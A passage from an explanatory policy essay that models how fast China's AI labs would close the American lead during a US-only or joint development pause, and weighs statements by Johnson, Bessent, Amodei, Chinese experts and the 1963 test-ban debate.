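This result is fragile because it depends on the follower's own research being so slow. At 27 per cent of the leader's speed, the follower would catch up after 9.1 months and reach the final milestone at around month 37, more than two months before the leader. The chip ratio suggests a speed of about 25 per cent, which is close enough to 27 that Washington could not safely assume it would win after waiting out the whole pause.

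The leader may also finish first too late for it to matter. Gan notes that a temporary lead could be valuable in itself if the follower used it before either country reached the end, and in this scenario the follower is ahead for about two years. The leader's sprint would also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project compares the chips that build up during a pause to "dry tinder" because they could cause extremely fast AI progress once an agreement collapsed.

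### What changes the answer most

If the leader stops alone, Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research by 10 per cent adds about a tenth of the lag to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10 per cent adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. With a seven-month lag and a 9.7-month catch-up time, the cut in own research adds 0.7 months and the cut in diffusion only 0.3. Restricting chips therefore becomes relatively more valuable if diffusion supplies less than 80 per cent of China's progress.

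Larger cuts delay catch-up, but not dramatically. In the fuller model, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity extends it to 13.3.

All these figures are based on cuts that start on the day the leader stops. Cuts that started earlier, while the leader was still moving at full speed, would extend the lead much more because the gap would have time to widen. In the simple equation with 80 per cent diffusion, halving diffusion would eventually widen a six-point gap to twelve and extend the catch-up time from about 12 months to 24. The gap would reach nine points in about ten months. A government that expected to pause in two years would therefore have good reason to act against distillation now.

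Early reports suggest that the two routes also work at different speeds. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed people who say that American defences against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation has a nearer-term effect because it slows the updates between flagship models, while limits on rented chips would have a major impact on the large training runs behind the flagships.

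If Chan is right, diffusion would matter more in a pause of a few months, and chips would matter more in a longer one. Gan's equation does not capture this difference, because in it a cut in either diffusion or chips slows the follower immediately.

The equation may also understate the effect of chip restrictions. If China lost all its rented clusters, which ChinaTalk estimates provide a third of its frontier training compute, the square-root rule implies that its own research would slow by 18 per cent and a twelve-month catch-up time would lengthen by little more than a month. Moonshot reportedly fears a much larger setback, partly because it relies unusually heavily on chips abroad, but also because it needs chips to make use of what it learns from American models. Gan adds the follower's own research to what it gains through diffusion, so a chip shortage reduces only the first. If the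 follower also needs chips to make use of what it copies, a shortage would reduce both.

Gan finds that the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring have the largest effects on how long an agreement between the two countries would last. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in the example would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The speed of AI progress outside the pause hardly matters, since doubling the time AI would need to reach the final milestone changes the agreement's end date by less than a week.

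Gan, the paper's sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. Readers can verify the simple formula by hand and run the fuller model on a web page Gan provides. The inputs are a bigger concern than the algebra. If only one country pauses, the lag matters most, because the catch-up time rises in proportion to it. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months, which changes the catch-up time by a factor of 3.5. Moving the diffusion share from 25 to 80 per cent changes it by a factor of about 1.7.

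A government can estimate the lag before a pause, but it would have trouble learning the diffusion share even after the pause began, because in the simple equation all followers start at the same speed whatever their diffusion share. After three months, a follower that began seven points behind would have closed 3.0 points with no diffusion and 2.5 points with a diffusion share of 80 per cent, a difference too small to measure reliably. After six months the difference would be clear, at 6.0 points against 4.3, but the follower with no diffusion would then be only a month from catching up.

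## The American and Chinese claims, tested

American officials who reject a pause mostly seem to have in mind one that China doesn't join. On 15 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He didn't say who else would stop, but the remark makes most sense if only America does. He rejected a transnational AI agency but expected President Trump and President Xi to "make commitments to one another", so he had not ruled out restraint by both countries.

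Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more explicit, predicting that "the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, the only possible pause is an American one. Bessent was in a good position to test his prediction because, as the Center for American Progress noted, he would lead the American delegation to the September talks on AI. The Center urged both sides to start discussing there how to moderate the speed of development.

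Johnson is mostly right about a long American moratorium. In the two main examples above, China catches up after ten to twelve months, and the United States loses about 70 per cent of its lead in the first six. His broader claim, made on CNN two days earlier, is much weaker. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports him as saying that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI.

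Most regulation slows AI developers far less than a moratorium does. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the main safety bills of that year would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. The bills would have made companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a 1 per cent increase in costs shortens the American lead by a day and a half, and a 10 per cent increase shortens it by two weeks.

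Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they want to. But if every American laboratory voluntarily stopped for a year, China would narrow the American lead as much as if Congress had made them stop, though the companies could change their minds faster than Congress could.

David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar" at the time of the Astral Codex Ten post, opposed safety regulation and also tried to loosen export controls. The post, which is openly hostile to him, argues that these positions are inconsistent. It cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add about ten times as much compute as China in 2026 with smuggling at its usual level, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct chip sales. If those ratios lasted, the lead that compute supports would fall from 11 months to a little over three, a bigger loss than a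 six-month American halt causes in the example above. China did not gain all those chips, largely because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. Still, anyone who rejects safety measures because they would shrink the lead needs a very good reason to support chip sales that would shrink it more.

### Amodei's case for spending part of the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the United States has room to slow down because it is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety research can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

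He argues that AI could allow the Chinese Communist Party to dominate democracies militarily, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, says he acknowledges that democracies can therefore slow down only as far as their lead allows. So he also wants to enlarge the lead. He proposes restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would also seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as verification permits.

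Amodei writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one extra year at half speed takes two years. If half of China's progress comes from diffusion, a seven-point American lead shrinks to 1.3 points in that time. Gaining two extra years takes four years and leaves a lead of 0.2 points. The United States would still be first, but it would have almost no lead left if it later needed to stop completely. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but for a slowdown of that size, this is true only if China slows too, or if the controls he proposes work very well.

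His second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. He wants Congress to consider a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). How much the wait would reduce the lead depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose they arrive every six months and, at worst, the wait adds its full length to each cycle.

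| Waiting period | American pace | Lead after one year, from 7 points | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Three-quarters of normal | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 90 days | Two-thirds of normal | 4.3 points | 2.3 points |

The table assumes that half of China's progress comes from diffusion and that no such rule applies in China. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. The United States could bear this loss for years without falling behind.

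In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to an American pause that China doesn't follow, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei's reasons leave this unclear. The first, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", doesn't apply to a pause that those states verifiably observe. The other two, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, are objections to any pause.

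Anthropic has also postponed the start of pre-training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

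The loss may well be substantial for Anthropic, which OpenAI or Google could overtake. But the national lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Even if every American laboratory had stopped completely for six weeks, a seven-point lead would have fallen only to 5.6 points.

All of this assumes that the lead is worth having. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The same question applies to Trump's remark, which Kumari quotes, that "whoever wins AI wins". Estimates of when Chinese models would catch up don't show how much would change if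 they did.

### Would American restraint slow both countries?

Some writers think the United States could slow AI worldwide without a treaty. mtslive's *America First* points out a tension between two popular claims, that China would overtake an America that slowed down and that China progresses by copying American models. If China does rely on copying, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too. *America First* calls this speculation and asks for measurements of how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, and says its estimates strengthen the case for American regulation without an agreement.

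But the two claims are compatible. In the catch-up examples above, China slows down after an American halt but still catches up. It would then pull ahead at half its old speed if half of its progress had come from diffusion, or at a fifth if 80 per cent had. An American halt could therefore slow the world's best AI considerably, and the United States could still lose its lead. That result might be acceptable to people who mainly want slower AI. Those who mainly want to stay ahead would need American laboratories to keep advancing at least as fast as China's own research.

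Timing is also a problem, because the gap would close fastest in the first months, before there was much sign that Chinese laboratories were slowing, and a government under pressure might well give up at that point. There is also a case for saving the lead, since if AI becomes more dangerous later, a month of caution then may be more valuable than a month now, and a country that has already used up its lead won't have that month. Amodei would presumably answer that current models are already worth studying and that what researchers learn from them will apply to later ones.

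Astral Codex Ten notes that China has its own debate over whether it can put safety first without losing to America, and suggests that American restraint would also give Chinese advocates of safety more room. The Chinese response to Amodei's first essay, however, was not encouraging on this point.

### Containment by other means?

In the state-run Global Times, Qi quotes three Chinese experts on the American debate. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, says that American companies want to stop competitors from narrowing the gap: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blames zero-sum thinking and says that the major economies need to coordinate.

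The claim that slowing down serves containment is wrong if only the United States slows, because the gap in ability shrinks in every version of the calculations where that happens. But Amodei proposes a slowdown together with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and his second essay supports three bills on chips, according to thezvi. Those measures are meant to hold China back, as he says himself. The Global Times called his first essay an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and the part about technological barriers is fair.

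Ma also predicted, wrongly, that no company would slow down. OpenAI had already paused some of its training the month before, and Anthropic postponed its next model two months later. But he was right that rivals would keep going, as Google's releases show.

Chinese officials have been less specific than the experts. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to talk of a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor rejected a joint limit. In July, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, TVN24 reports. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that hostile forces were using AI against China, and named Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to its cybersecurity. If Chen believes this, he has some reason to want American models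 to stop improving, whatever he thinks of American motives.

One Chinese engineer's view is harder to classify. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because other companies would end his career anyway, and says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". A pause by everyone would remove that reason. But Liu also says he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and a pause at today's levels would leave an American company in control of it.

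### Why a follower might accept an unfair freeze

A freeze at unequal levels can be unfair even if the follower would later catch up, because the follower is at a disadvantage for as long as it stays behind. Suppose China would otherwise close a six-point gap at a steady rate over two years. If a three-year freeze comes first, China still draws level, but three years later. Adding up the gap month by month gives 72 point-months without the freeze and 288 with it, so China's total disadvantage is four times as large.

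That disadvantage is partly commercial, since the leader can sell better models throughout, and partly about security. Noahpinion argues that AI hacking lacks the mutual deterrence of nuclear weapons, because the country with better AI could attack the other's banks and use the same AI to defend its own. The post imagines China as the attacker, but Beijing could make the same argument about the United States.

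The starting date is also unfair if the leader picks it. Identical rules would still favour whichever country was ahead that day, and Washington would be unlikely to sign if China were six points ahead. According to mtslive, Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI.

A follower has to compare a freeze with what it expects from racing. Suppose Beijing thinks that three more years of racing have an 80 per cent chance of leaving China 24 points behind and a 20 per cent chance of putting it six points ahead. On average, China would end up 18 points behind, so a freeze that leaves it six points behind is much better, even before counting the risk of accidents. If the odds were reversed, China would on average end up level, and the freeze would be worse than racing.

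This is why Noahpinion expects China to cooperate more readily if the United States is comfortably ahead, as does Anthropic in its scenarios for 2028. Ma, however, thinks Chinese models are improving fast enough to frighten American companies, and a government that believed him would see little reason to pause.

China's wider strategy might make a freeze more attractive to its leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese plan is to accept a lag of a year or two in models, spend about ten years catching up in chips, and win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. A pause that stopped only the training of better models would not restrict the work on chips or the wider use of AI. But according to the same post, Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. If they don't expect a decisive American breakthrough, they have less reason to make concessions to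 prevent one.

### The test ban of 1963

Americans have argued before about whether a joint limit would protect their country's lead. In August 1963 the Senate held hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the treaty would prolong American technological superiority because underground testing was harder and more expensive, and the United States had more experience with it.

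Some military critics expected the reverse, including General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, far larger than any American one. Opponents feared that it had learned things about very large weapons and missile defence that Americans could not learn without atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, after the administration had promised the military a vigorous programme of underground testing.

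The two superpowers went on to carry out well over 1,000 underground tests, roughly twice as many tests as they had carried out before the treaty. This undermined the critics' prediction. American designers kept improving their warheads, and in 1971 they tested a missile-defence warhead of about five megatons beneath an Alaskan island. The United States never matched the 50-megaton bomb, but more accurate missiles made such large weapons less useful.

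McNamara's prediction was more accurate for a while. The United States deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union took about five years to follow. But the treaty did not limit the number of missiles, and by then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. Nobody can say how the rivalry would have gone without the treaty, so neither side's argument can be tested conclusively.

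The treaty resembled a ceiling on AI training that leaves research legal and chips unlimited. Both sides in the hearings focused on what the treaty would stop, but much of the later change in the balance came from missile building, which it allowed. The comparison is weaker on cheating, because other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, while a hidden training run gives off no such signal.

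### Where the claims really conflict

McNamara and his critics disagreed about a single treaty. Much of the present argument concerns different pauses.

| Claim | Pause it assumes | Result by the estimates above |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson: a moratorium loses the American edge | Only the United States stops | Right if it lasts about a year |
| Amodei: pacing need not sacrifice the lead | Democracies slow down, with tighter controls on China | First place probably holds, but the lead shrinks unless the controls work |
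| mtslive: American restraint might slow both | Only the United States slows down | China slows, but the gap still shrinks |
| Ma: slowing down protects the American advantage | China slows down too | Right if both stop and export controls stay |

Johnson and Ma can both be right because Johnson assumes that China keeps developing AI during a pause, while Ma assumes that it slows down. Amodei and Johnson both oppose an American halt. They disagree mainly about how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, and whether the law should require it to do so.

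Bessent's claim that China won't pause conflicts with the hope for a treaty. Guo's statement and the agreement to hold talks are compatible with either. China's answer would become clear only if Washington proposed specific limits and said what it would stop in return.

Noahpinion argues that a larger American lead would make Beijing more cooperative, while Zhou thinks that American efforts to stay ahead damage the coordination that AI requires. The catch-up estimates give Noahpinion some support, because a follower that is further behind needs longer to catch up in secret, which gives inspectors more time to notice. But the United States would enlarge its lead mainly through the chip controls and distillation defences that Chinese critics already cite as proof of containment. China might then have more to gain from signing a pause, but less reason to believe that Washington would ever let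 it end on equal terms.
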